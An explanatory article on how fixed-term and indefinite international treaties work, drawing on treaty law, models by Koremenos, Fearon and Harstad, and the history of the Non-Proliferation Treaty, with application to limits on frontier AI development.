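# Temporary and permanent international commitments for governing transformative technology under uncertainty

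## What makes an international commitment temporary or permanent

An international commitment is a promise one state makes to others, such as to keep no more than a set number of missiles or to train no AI system above a certain size. Some commitments run for a fixed number of years and lapse unless the parties extend them. Others have no end date, though the parties may be able to revise them or leave. The difference matters a great deal for a powerful new technology, because governments have to choose rules before anyone knows which are right. A limit that looks sensible when it is agreed may turn out a decade later to restrict the wrong thing or to leave one party far behind. Waiting to sign until more is known is also risky, because the technology keeps developing in the meantime.

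A government can commit for a fixed term, commit indefinitely with some way to revise or leave, or hold off on committing. How much these options differ depends partly on the general law of treaties, which provides default rules where an agreement has none of its own.

### How a treaty ends

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the parties call it. Governments can also make purely political commitments, as the signatories of the Artemis Accords on space exploration have done. A state that drops a political commitment may damage its reputation, but it does not break a treaty, and the rules on ending treaties do not apply.

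Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith for as long as it is in force. Under Article 42, a state may end or leave a treaty only by a route that the treaty or the Convention provides, and regret over signing is not in itself a ground for leaving.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty ordinarily ends in one of two ways. It can end under its own provisions, for instance on an expiry date, or at any time if all the parties consent. No treaty is therefore permanent if all its parties want to end it. They can also amend it by agreement (Article 39) or replace it with a later treaty on the same subject (Article 59). An indefinite treaty restricts the freedom of one state acting alone. When a treaty has many parties, those reluctant to change it are also protected, because an amendment does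 not bind a party that has not accepted it unless the treaty provides otherwise.

If a treaty says nothing about termination or withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that no party may withdraw. The exceptions are treaties whose parties can be shown to have intended a right to withdraw and treaties whose nature implies one. Even then, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. Treaties are therefore permanent by default, and drafters who want something else have to write it down. Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) suggests reading fixed terms as deliberate departures from this default.

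Ending a treaty does not undo its past effects. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties releases the parties from further performance but preserves the rights and legal situations they created by carrying the treaty out. If a treaty has transferred something of value, its expiry does not by itself reverse the transfer. A temporary commitment can therefore have lasting effects, which is easy to forget when negotiators present a short term as harmless.

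### Why changed circumstances seldom release a state

Article 62 allows a state to leave a treaty when circumstances have fundamentally changed, but its terms are so narrow that hardly any state has met them. *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?* (Kulaga, 2019) breaks the test into five conditions (the doctrine's Latin name means roughly "things standing as they are"). The change must be fundamental, the parties must not have foreseen it, and it must concern circumstances that existed when they concluded the treaty. Those circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state cannot invoke the doctrine against a treaty that fixes a boundary, or when its own breach caused the change.

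The leading case concerns the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros project, a system of dams and locks on the Danube that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build and run jointly. Hungary later abandoned its share of the works, and Czechoslovakia went ahead with a substitute scheme on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary gave notice that it would terminate the treaty six days later. The treaty had no termination clause. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that the parties had set up a durable regime of joint investment, so Hungary could end it only on the limited grounds in the Vienna Convention.

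Hungary argued, among other things, that circumstances had changed fundamentally. Socialism had collapsed in both countries, the project looked less profitable, scientists knew more about environmental damage, and environmental law had developed. The judges rejected this argument. They found that political conditions in 1977 were not closely enough tied to the treaty's purpose, which was energy, flood control and navigation, and that profitability had not fallen enough to transform the parties' obligations. They did not think the new environmental knowledge was "completely unforeseen", and the treaty had articles through which the parties could have taken it into account. They added that both sides had broken the treaty but that this had not ended it, so both were still parties.

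The condition about what the parties could foresee is the most difficult one for technology governance. Kulaga notes that it is in tension with another condition, since the circumstance must be clearly connected to the treaty's purpose, but not so clearly that its change was foreseeable. Both conditions are very hard to meet together in a treaty about a fast-moving technology, because all the parties know the technology will change and are usually negotiating for that reason.

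The same difficulty applies to a suggestion in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper on how an agreement to restrict AI development might end. Finke thinks a likely trigger for Article 62 would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That may be right, but it will be hard to describe this scenario afterwards as unforeseen if people discussed it in print before the treaty existed. A government that worries about it would be wiser to put an exit in the text, and Finke recommends a withdrawal clause largely for this reason.

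The plea has occasionally succeeded outside the courts. The Philippines accepted that the disappearance of East Germany had released the parties from a trade agreement. In 2001 Poland invoked its new constitution against a group of old cultural and scientific agreements with communist or formerly communist states. Cambodia and Mongolia agreed, and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Laos raised no objection. In such cases no party had much interest in keeping the treaty, so the result is close to termination by consent.

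Where the other side does care, states have mostly invoked the doctrine to justify steps they had already taken. Russia cited a fundamental change of circumstances in 2016 when it suspended an agreement with the United States on disposing of plutonium, pointing to sanctions and the expansion of NATO's military presence. Kulaga connects such episodes with an older theory, which the Convention's drafters had rejected, that a state may drop any treaty that endangers its vital interests. Binder (2022), in *The 25th Anniversary of the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Case*, also counts fundamental change among the "most limited" instruments for dealing with environmental concerns. Negotiators who expect to learn something important after signature cannot rely on general law to adjust the commitment in response.

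### The range of designs

The parties to a treaty can specify in its text how their obligations end. The duration clause sets how long the obligations last. A sunset clause is a duration clause that ends an obligation on a set date unless the parties act to renew it, and its renewal rule determines who must agree, and by when, for the commitment to continue. A review clause requires or allows the parties to re-examine the treaty at a set time without ending it. A withdrawal clause lets one party leave, usually after notice and sometimes only for stated reasons.

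Several of the examples below come from nuclear arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried more than one treaty design. START, signed in 1991, reduced their long-range nuclear forces, and New START replaced it in 2010 after an intermediate treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against such weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with about 190 parties, is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states.

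| Design | What happens to the obligations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | They end on a set date, with no provision for more time | New START, once the parties had used up its five-year extension |
| Expiry with renewal | They end on a set date unless the parties extend them | START: fifteen years, then a five-year extension by agreement |
| Interim agreement | They apply while the parties negotiate final terms | The first agreements on Intelsat, the satellite communications network |
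| Indefinite with review | They continue, and the parties re-examine them at set times | The Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1995, with a conference every five years |
| Indefinite with withdrawal | They continue, but one party may leave after notice | The ABM Treaty: six months' notice |
| Indefinite with no exit | They continue unless all the parties agree to end them | The United Nations Charter |

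Real treaties combine these features. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has both a withdrawal clause and review conferences, and START let a party leave early if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, doesn't fit any row well because it had a minimum life of about fourteen years, after which any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice.

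The table does not include relaxation conditions, meaning stated events or findings that loosen a restriction, because the record has no examples of them. Finke examined eight treaties and treaty systems on arms and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty, such as proof that the danger had passed. The exit provisions dealt mainly with a state that wanted to leave although the goal had not been reached. A relaxation condition would therefore be fairly new among these treaties.

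In most of these designs, a commitment is temporary if it expires unless the parties act to extend it, and permanent if it continues unless they act to end it. Interim agreements are an exception. They are temporary because the parties intend to replace them, and they may well continue for as long as the replacement is delayed. The labels are poor predictors of how long the rules will last. The ABM Treaty was of unlimited duration but ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew. In the other direction, Jean Galbraith's chapter in the *Netherlands Yearbook of International Law 2014* (edited by Ambrus and Wessel, 2015) covers temporary regimes as foundations for permanent ones, with refugee law, international criminal law and climate change as the cases.

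In arms control and technology governance, a "sunset clause" ends an obligation. Investment treaty lawyers use the term for nearly the opposite, a clause that keeps protecting existing investments for years after a state has left the treaty. The Energy Charter's note *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* uses the term in this sense. Under Article 47 of the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy, the protection lasts for twenty years after withdrawal. A government that tried to escape the twenty years by pleading changed circumstances would probably have to satisfy the same conditions that Hungary failed to meet.

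### How common fixed terms are

Most treaties, unlike the United Nations Charter, are made to last for a limited time. Koremenos drew a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series, the official register of agreements. The typical agreement in the sample has a finite duration, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones. The average agreement also contains a withdrawal provision, so a fixed term and a right to leave often appear together.

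These figures suggest that states do not always want the longest and tightest commitments they can get. They would if all that mattered were making their promises credible by tying their own hands, a familiar idea in the study of international relations. Koremenos argues that states fit the terms of an agreement to the problem they face. Doubt about whether cooperation will still benefit them in every future condition can stop them from cooperating at all, and a finite term is one way around this obstacle because it gives them time to learn.

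The sample has limits as a guide to dangerous technologies. It gives a routine trade arrangement between two neighbours the same weight as a disarmament treaty. The high share of agreements with fixed terms is also evidence only that governments find such terms acceptable, not that a fixed-term restriction would hold when one party badly wanted to be free of it. Still, it would not be unusual for a state to propose a time-limited commitment.

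### Three kinds of uncertainty

The best duration for a commitment depends on what kind of uncertainty the parties face. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which discusses early agreements about a world with very advanced AI, distinguishes three kinds: uncertainty about the size of the pie, about each party's share of it, and about moral and other theoretical questions. These categories also apply to other technologies if the first is widened to cover how the technology will develop, including its dangers.

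Uncertainty about development is the most familiar kind. Suppose that states cap the computing power used to train any AI system. Finke points out that such a cap would not halt progress, because better training data and algorithms would let developers do more with the same amount of computation. A fixed cap would therefore permit more capable systems over time. Time and observation reduce this uncertainty at least in part, which is a reason to revisit the cap.

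Uncertainty about how the gains will be divided, by contrast, can make agreement easier. Two powers that each think they have an even chance of coming out ahead may both prefer a guaranteed share to the gamble. Once it is clear who has won, the winner has little reason to offer the deal. Forethought compares this with insurance, which must be bought before lightning strikes. So better information, which helps negotiators set a sensible cap, can prevent a deal over shares.

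The parties may also be uncertain about what they ought to want. Governments might know exactly what a technology can do and who would profit from it, and still not know what would be right. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space as examples, and favours explicitly temporary commitments where people lack the wisdom to decide. Settling such questions takes argument and reflection as well as measurements and test results, and nobody can say with much confidence that five years, or twenty, would be enough.

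## How a fixed term lets states learn before they commit

States that are unsure how an agreement's gains will be divided can sign for a limited time, see how it works, and then settle permanent terms. Barbara Koremenos formally modeled this idea in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001; reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg, *International Law and International Relations*, 2007). The model covers uncertainty about who will gain. When states are unsure which policy is right, the case for a short term rests instead on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

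Koremenos started from the economics of contracts. A longer contract spreads the expense of negotiating over more years, but it also binds the parties for longer if the terms turn out badly. Firms can rely on courts to enforce their contracts, but states have no such authority above them, so in the model a state can break an agreement but loses something by doing so.

### The learning model

Two states can gain by cooperating, and they know how large the joint gain will be. They agree on how they expect to divide it but do not know how it will actually be divided. Koremenos gives the example of a research venture with a profit of $25 billion. Two equally strong states invest the same amount and expect $12.5 billion each, but neither knows in advance whose industry will make better use of the resulting technology.

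Let g be the total gain and m the first state's expected share. The two states' outcomes in each period, measured against what they would have expected without an agreement, are:

Y₁ = m + e + u₁

Y₂ = g − (m + e) + u₂

The term e is the agreement shock, the amount by which the actual division differs from the expected one. It is set randomly once, at the start, and one state loses whatever the other gains from it. The u terms are noise, meaning luck that is unrelated to the agreement and changes every period.

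The states see only the totals. If the first state expected a national income of $1 trillion and gets $1.05 trillion, the extra $50 billion might come from the venture or from a good harvest, and one year of results is not enough to tell which. Over several years the noise tends to average out while e stays the same, so the estimate improves.

In the simplest version there are two periods:

1. The states agree on the expected division. They also choose between a single agreement for both periods and a one-period agreement with a renegotiation after it.
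2. The first period passes, and both states use the results to revise their beliefs about e.
3. If they chose the short agreement, it ends and they bargain again. They adjust the terms so that each once more expects its original share. In the research venture, the state whose industry had done better would now put in more of the money.
4. If they chose the long agreement, the terms stay as they were. A state that has done badly can break the agreement and pay the penalty.

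In a more general version with no final period, the states go through one trial and then commit to a renegotiated agreement with no end date.

The expiry in the third step is essential. A state that has done well has no reason to reopen a permanent agreement. When a fixed term runs out, neither state has an agreement, so even the lucky one must bargain to keep any of its benefits. A duty to hold talks while the old terms continued would put less pressure on that state.

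The result also depends on how hard the model assumes it is to negotiate and break agreements. If negotiating took no effort or resources, states would renegotiate whenever they learned something, and all agreements would be short. If breaking an agreement had no negative consequences, they would sign permanent ones and leave those that went badly. If they could write a contract covering every possible event, they would never need to renegotiate.

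### When renegotiation is worth its cost

Suppose an agreement will yield 100 in its second period and the two sides mean to split it 50/50. The split may drift to 80/20 or 20/80, with equal chance. Each side can still expect 50 on average. Now suppose that the value of a share to each side is its square root, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The gamble then has an expected value of

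½√80 + ½√20 ≈ 6.71,

which is the square root of 45. Each side would be just as happy with a certain 45. If a renegotiation would reliably bring the split back to 50/50, each would pay up to 5 for it. At a cost of 3 per side they should plan to renegotiate, and at a cost of 6 they should sign a permanent agreement and accept the risk.

The answer changes if the split could move only to 60/40 or 40/60. The gamble would then be worth about 49.5, and renegotiation would be worth no more than about 0.5. Risk-neutral states would give up nothing to renegotiate in either case, so the model must assume that states are risk-averse.

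Noise lowers the value of renegotiating because it hides what the parties need to know. With the larger drift, suppose there is only an even chance that the first period will reveal which way the split has moved. If it doesn't, the parties renew the old terms and take the gamble. The prospect is now worth about 47.5 to each side, so the plan to renegotiate gains them only about 2.5, which no longer justifies a cost of 3. They bear that cost even when they have learned nothing, because the first agreement expires either way and they have to negotiate a new one.

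Koremenos derived both effects for the general model and illustrated them with simulations. With a moderate agreement shock and plenty of noise, the states did better with one long agreement. As large shocks became more likely, they did better with the renegotiated agreement. When Koremenos held the shock constant and raised the noise from zero, the preference moved back towards the long agreement. Both designs gave an expected utility of about 5.4, compared with 5.1 to 5.2 for no agreement, so in these simulations having an agreement mattered much more than choosing the right length. The length becomes critical when the wrong one would keep a state from signing.

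In the version with no final period, states in a noisier environment choose a longer first term because they need more observations. A very short sunset clause could therefore be a poor choice for a technology whose effects take a decade to show, because the parties would have to negotiate again when they knew little more than they did the first time.

Some of the model's assumptions fit a powerful technology badly. Koremenos holds bargaining power constant, so renegotiation restores the original division of gains. But if the state that gained more has also become stronger, it will insist on keeping some of its advantage, which makes the prospect of renegotiation worth less to risk-averse states when they first sign. Koremenos acknowledges this, but replies that the gains from some agreements are small relative to a national economy and that the effects of many agreements between the same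 two states tend to average out. Neither reply applies well to a single technology that could transform whole economies. The model also assumes that states start with the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is, but real governments may disagree completely.

Learning can also end cooperation. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements that favour one side, where nobody knows at first which side that is and either can leave at any time. The model is meant for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, where states learn whom the rules favour only as disputes arise. Each side joins while it hopes to be the favoured one and leaves once it is convinced that it is not. Such agreements can end earlier or later than is best for the parties jointly. Vaguer rules slow learning and so prolong the agreement. In Koremenos's model, the parties avoid an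 early end by compensating the loser when they renegotiate, so learning helps them only if they can still agree on that compensation.

### Evidence from large samples of treaties

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) tested the theory on a random sample of international agreements. Under the theory, finite durations should be more common where uncertainty is greater and where states are more averse to risk, and less common where finite terms are more burdensome. The results strongly supported all three predictions.

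Uncertainty is hard to measure, and a careless test could be circular: a researcher who knew that an agreement had a fixed term might infer that its parties were uncertain. Koremenos's *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) explains that, to avoid this, the larger project had one set of coders judge the problems the states faced and a different set record the agreement's design. To rate uncertainty as high, coders had to argue that shocks could substantially shift the gains over time, or that there was great doubt about how the agreement would work. Of the 234 agreements in the full dataset, 60 percent met that standard.

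These tests are good evidence that governments choose fixed terms when they are unsure. They are weaker evidence that governments learn during the term and use that knowledge well when they renegotiate, because a sample of treaty texts doesn't show whether either happened.

Besides uncertainty, existing agreements between the parties can also influence duration. Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, reanalysed the 2005 data and added a variable for whether the parties already had agreements with each other. They argue that if states design agreements deliberately, designs that worked before should affect later ones. They found that partners with existing agreements were more likely to set time limits and less likely to include exit clauses or outside dispute settlement. One plausible reason is that states with a record of cooperation expect to be able to renew. Rivals signing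 their first agreement on a new technology would have less reason to expect this, even if they were just as uncertain about the gains.

### Why a shorter promise can be easier to believe

Koremenos argues that in an unpredictable field, a fixed term makes a state's promise credible. Other states can believe a five-year promise if the government will probably still want to keep it in five years, but they have less reason to believe a permanent one when everyone can foresee conditions in which the government would break it. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko instead treated longer duration as a sign of greater commitment. Nyarko studied the United States, which can bind itself by a treaty that the Senate approves or by a simpler executive agreement. He found that treaties stay longer on the official list of those in force, and concluded that they signal a higher level of commitment. Koremenos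 objected that many agreements leave the list because the parties designed them to end.

Koremenos's main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted room to expand. A fixed term made the agreement possible because each side could accept the quotas for a few years. The parties changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent to 30.8 percent between the first agreement and the last. Koremenos contrasts the coffee agreement with the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date but arguably required less change in government behavior.

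The United States, a major coffee importer, joined the coffee agreement to prop up Latin American economies during the Cold War, and eventually left at the end of a term. In 2001 Koremenos cited this exit as an example of the risk of renegotiation. The 2019 essay treats the end of the coffee cartel as a success, because the problems behind it had gone away. Both descriptions are fair, but exporters who still wanted a higher price may have preferred the first.

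Koremenos also argues that one reason states seldom break agreements is that they choose suitable durations. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, in an article in the same collection, suggest that compliance is good because treaties often require little more than states would have done anyway. The coffee quotas were a real departure from free trade, so this explanation does not refute Koremenos's argument. But that argument concerns compliance during the term. When a restriction guards against a lasting danger, the other parties also need to know what will happen after the term ends.

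### Who resisted a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in 1968 and in force since 1970, is the main case in the 2001 article. As in the general model, it has a single trial period followed by an indefinite commitment. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they were to have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the states that already had nuclear weapons undertook to pursue disarmament under Article VI.

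The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a treaty without an end date. Onderco recounts in *Networked Nonproliferation* that American officials expected a review conference after five years to satisfy everyone else, but it did not, and much of the resistance came from America's own allies. West Germany feared that its industry would fall behind in modern technology. Italy worried about the balance of power in Europe, and about whether the continent could unite under a treaty that permanently ranked France and Britain above Germany and Italy. Its negotiator, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against putting future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst. Switzerland, which belonged to no alliance, thought nuclear science was developing too quickly and unpredictably for a permanent commitment. It also refused to commit indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own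 arms.

Koremenos describes other worries about the treaty. Allies that relied on American protection did not want a treaty that might outlast their alliances. Japan's nuclear industry feared that inspectors would have to shut down plants to check the fuel. In a 1968 United Nations debate, 62 percent of speakers raised concerns about how the treaty would protect states that gave up nuclear weapons.

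Supporters of a permanent treaty had a serious argument too. If states knew when the treaty would end, they would feel pressure to have nuclear weapons ready by then. Supporters also thought that further disarmament measures would need a lasting foundation.

Koremenos explains the split by the size of the possible losses. The nuclear powers had almost no chance of a large loss from the treaty. A state without nuclear weapons might give them up permanently and then find that its enemies had them. It could therefore prefer a trial period even if it expected to gain as much on average as the nuclear powers did.

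During negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Italy proposed a fixed term of unspecified length that would renew automatically for every state that did not give six months' notice. The Soviet Union objected that this made leaving too easy. The United States and the Soviet Union kept an initial term but replaced individual exits at its end with a collective decision. Under Article X, a conference would meet after twenty-five years and decide by majority whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods".

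West Germany had wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to last five to ten years, not twenty-five. According to Onderco, security treaties with a limited duration have an average term of only about five years. In the model, a long trial is better when a treaty's effects are hard to identify. They were very hard to identify here, because a country with slow growth could hardly tell whether the treaty was to blame. But Mohamed Shaker, the historian of the negotiations, suggests a simpler reason for the twenty-five-year term, which is that the nuclear age was itself barely that old.

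### What the parties learned, and what they traded in 1995

Some of the early fears faded with experience. The parties separated civilian from military uses of nuclear technology, France and Germany became alternative suppliers, and the treaty did not stop European integration. By 1985 the United States was making new nuclear cooperation agreements only with non-nuclear states that had joined this treaty or a similar one for Latin America. It had also funded 111 technical projects in developing countries that were parties. This supports Koremenos's view that the parties used the first term to learn.

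The allies changed their minds only partly because of what they learned about the treaty. Onderco points out that the United States also compensated them with conventional military help and security assurances, and that several European countries had come to see nuclear weapons as undesirable. By 1995 the opposition came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Its members complained about disarmament, the commitment the nuclear powers had done least to fulfil.

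Critics of extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely proposed three alternatives, each meant to keep the nuclear powers under pressure. Under a "green light" plan, the treaty would have continued from one fixed period to the next only if the parties voted for it. Under a "red light" plan, it would have continued unless they voted to stop. The third plan would have attached conditions to the extension. By Koremenos's account, nearly all the 163 parties that met in New York wanted the treaty to continue, and they debated whether to extend it indefinitely or for a series of twenty-five-year periods. Canada argued that an indefinite treaty would permanently hold the nuclear powers to their promise to disarm, and this argument prevailed.

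On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In exchange, the non-nuclear states obtained a package of political commitments:

- **Reviews.** A stronger process for the five-yearly conferences, with preparatory meetings in the years before each one.
- **Disarmament.** A set of principles and objectives, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, early talks on a ban on producing material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals.
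- **The Middle East.** A resolution calling for a zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, which mattered especially to the Arab states.

In Koremenos's model, the parties renegotiate to rebalance the terms of the agreement itself, and they have no agreement if they fail. The 1995 conference, by contrast, could decide only how long the existing treaty would last, and Article X did not offer immediate termination as an option. The package left the treaty's text unchanged, so the nuclear powers received a permanent extension at once, while the non-nuclear states received promises about the future.

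### The complaint about lost leverage

The promises have fared poorly. States signed a test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and there is still no treaty on material for nuclear weapons. The plan for a Middle East zone led to further disputes, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement at the review conference over a proposal for a conference on the zone. Critics of the 1995 decision therefore complain that the non-nuclear states gave up their leverage, since the nuclear powers needed votes to keep the treaty only while it had an end date.

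The complaint has some merit, but the leverage was probably never very strong. Letting the treaty lapse would have exposed the non-nuclear states to nuclear-armed neighbours, which most of them plainly did not want. They could credibly threaten only to extend it for another fixed period, with another decision at the end. That would still have been of some use, since the nuclear powers would have had to make their case again.

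The 2026 review conference shows how little bargaining power the permanent arrangement gives them. After four weeks in New York, it ended on 22 May, the third in a row to finish without an agreed outcome document. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts but did not put the last one forward for adoption. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the final breakdown to a dispute between the United States and Iran. The United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The 2022 conference failed similarly, when Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

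Even a successful conference would have given the non-nuclear states little. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), successive drafts dropped or weakened both criticism of the nuclear powers' growing arsenals and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) describes the final draft as "very modest", though it would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the conference's failure on the nuclear powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously as well as on the war in Iran.

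None of this affected the treaty's legal force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, reminded the parties that their obligations remained. The next review conference will meet in 2031. If the 1995 conference had chosen twenty-five-year periods instead, the first would have expired in 2020, between the failures of 2015 and 2022. The non-nuclear states would then have had something to bargain with, and all the parties would have had to consider whether they could still agree to keep the treaty.

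## How the length of a treaty changes bargaining and investment

The length of a treaty affects how hard governments bargain over the original terms and how much they then invest in coping with them, even before anyone has learned anything from the treaty. A short term probably makes the first agreement easier to reach, but it can discourage the investment that would make the treaty's limits bearable.

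### Why a longer future can delay agreement

Theories of international cooperation long held that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for decades. Each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats, and the threat is stronger when there is more cooperation to lose. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted this but pointed out that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them. The longer the terms will last, the more each state gains by holding out for better ones.

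Suppose two states are choosing between two versions of a treaty. Both states would be better off with either version than with no treaty, but each would gain 10 a year more from its preferred version. That advantage adds up to 50 over a five-year term and 500 over fifty years. If a state loses 20 for each year without a treaty, getting its preferred version would make up for a delay of two and a half years with the five-year term and twenty-five years with the fifty-year term. Discounting at 5 percent a year reduces the two advantages to about 43 and 183, but the longer treaty still gives a state much more reason to wait.

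Fearon modeled the negotiation as a war of attrition, in which both sides bear the cost of having no deal until one gives in. Let x and y be the first state's yearly gains under the two deals, with x the larger. The second state gets 1 − x or 1 − y. The yearly costs of having no deal are c₁ and c₂, and r is the rate at which both states discount the future. If neither concedes at once, the expected delay is

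(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0 and both costs are 5, so each state's preferred deal is 20 percent better for it than the other deal, relative to having no deal. With a discount rate of 10 percent, the expected delay is one year, and the states settle within a year about 63 percent of the time. With a discount rate of 2 percent, the expected delay is five years.

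The formula applies to cooperation without an end date, but Fearon extended the result to cooperation that lasts a fixed time. On average, the states settle sooner when that time is shorter. The quick agreement on provisional terms for Intelsat fits this prediction.

Fearon's argument does not fully carry over to treaties that expire. In his fixed-length case, the gains run out, as when central banks act together to steady a currency. When a treaty expires, the gains from cooperation are usually still available, and the parties negotiate again. A short term lowers the stakes only if they expect the next negotiation to be open. Fearon notes that repeated bargaining creates precedents. If states think a five-year quota will be the starting point for the next twenty years, they will fight over it almost as if it were permanent.

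The model also allows only two possible deals, whereas real negotiators can compromise between them. If each side knows how the other values every outcome, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement, however long the future is. If they don't know, predictions differ. In some models, delay disappears as the sides lose less by waiting, while in others it grows because a state with a strong position has to hold out longer to prove that it has one. A long term therefore may not always cause a stalemate, though it can.

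### Evidence from arms and trade talks

Fearon's main example is the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to face each other for a long time, which, according to the older theory, should have helped them stop a costly arms race. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. This gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles was willing to pay for the arms race because he expected the Soviets to give in first.

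Trade negotiators have behaved similarly. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies. These cases are good evidence that states hold out for better terms, but weaker evidence about the effects of treaty length, because the deadlines applied to the talks and not to the agreements.

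Fearon's closest comparison is between border settlements, which governments expect to last, and agreements on short-lived problems. Russia and Japan have argued for decades over the Kuril Islands, while governments often agree quickly on a currency intervention or a peacekeeping mission. The model predicts this difference, but territory also arouses stronger feelings than exchange rates do. Fearon offered these comparisons as a preliminary assessment, not an extensive test of the theory.

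### Why a short agreement discourages investment

Short agreements bring the next negotiation closer, which creates a problem economists call hold-up. A party invests too little because it expects the others to use its investment against it in that negotiation. An article from the University of Oslo gives an example from the European Union. When the members negotiated over cutting emissions, Poland argued that Denmark could make cuts more easily because it had invested heavily in wind power.

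Harstad (2012), in *Climate Contracts*, analysed this problem in a model of countries that share a climate. Each country benefits from using energy and suffers from the total stock of greenhouse gases. It can burn fossil fuel or invest in technology that supplies energy without emissions. The treaty limits emissions but leaves investment to each government, as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did. The countries move in this order:

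1. They negotiate emission limits for one or more periods.
2. Each country decides how much to invest.
3. Each country complies with its limit and makes up the rest of its energy from its own technology.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until the treaty ends. They then negotiate again, and each still has whatever technology has survived.

In the new negotiation, a country with good technology gets a stricter limit because it can meet it cheaply. Every country ends up with the same amount of energy to use, regardless of how much it invested before.

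Suppose that a unit of technology costs 100, and that the part of it surviving into the next period will save 80 in new investment, after discounting. If the treaty already fixes the next period's limits, the investing country keeps the whole saving and its net cost is 20. If ten countries are about to renegotiate, they will in effect share the saving. The investor keeps only 8, so its net cost is 92. Harstad (2010), in *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games*, an earlier version of the 2012 article, gives the two net costs as

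K(1 − δq) and K(1 − δq/n)

where K is the price of the technology, q the share that survives, δ the weight a country gives to the next period, and n the number of countries.

Investment therefore stays at the best level until the treaty's last period and then drops. In a one-period treaty, the only period is also the last, so the parties always invest too little. Harstad's remedy is to set stricter limits in a short treaty, and in the final period of a longer one, so that countries need the technology to stay within them. This conflicts with the common idea that states should start with a short, undemanding treaty.

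*The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (Harstad, 2016) found that a very short agreement can leave every country worse off than having no treaty. If the technology takes longer to build than the treaty lasts, countries have to invest before they negotiate. Each then has less reason to invest, because it expects the others to demand more from it in the negotiations if it has invested, and because it expects the coming agreement to reduce the danger anyway. Countries are more likely to end up worse off when there are many of them and the technology is expensive and durable.

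### The best length

If the countries knew the future and could negotiate for free, the best treaty in Harstad's model would last as long as they could commit themselves. An end date becomes useful when they are uncertain how harmful emissions will be and cannot set a limit in the treaty for every possibility. They must then weigh the investment lost before each negotiation against the damage from outdated limits.

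The best term for a treaty is shorter when uncertainty is greater, and longer when the technology is durable or when one country's investment also helps others directly, for instance because they can copy it. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) gives the level of uncertainty, measured as a variance, above which a treaty should have an end date. This threshold rises with the square of the technology's cost, so if the cost doubles, the variance must be four times as large to justify an end date.

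In Koremenos's model, the drawback of negotiating again is the effort it takes. Harstad adds the investments that the parties don't make because they know another negotiation is coming, a loss that doesn't appear in any diplomatic budget.

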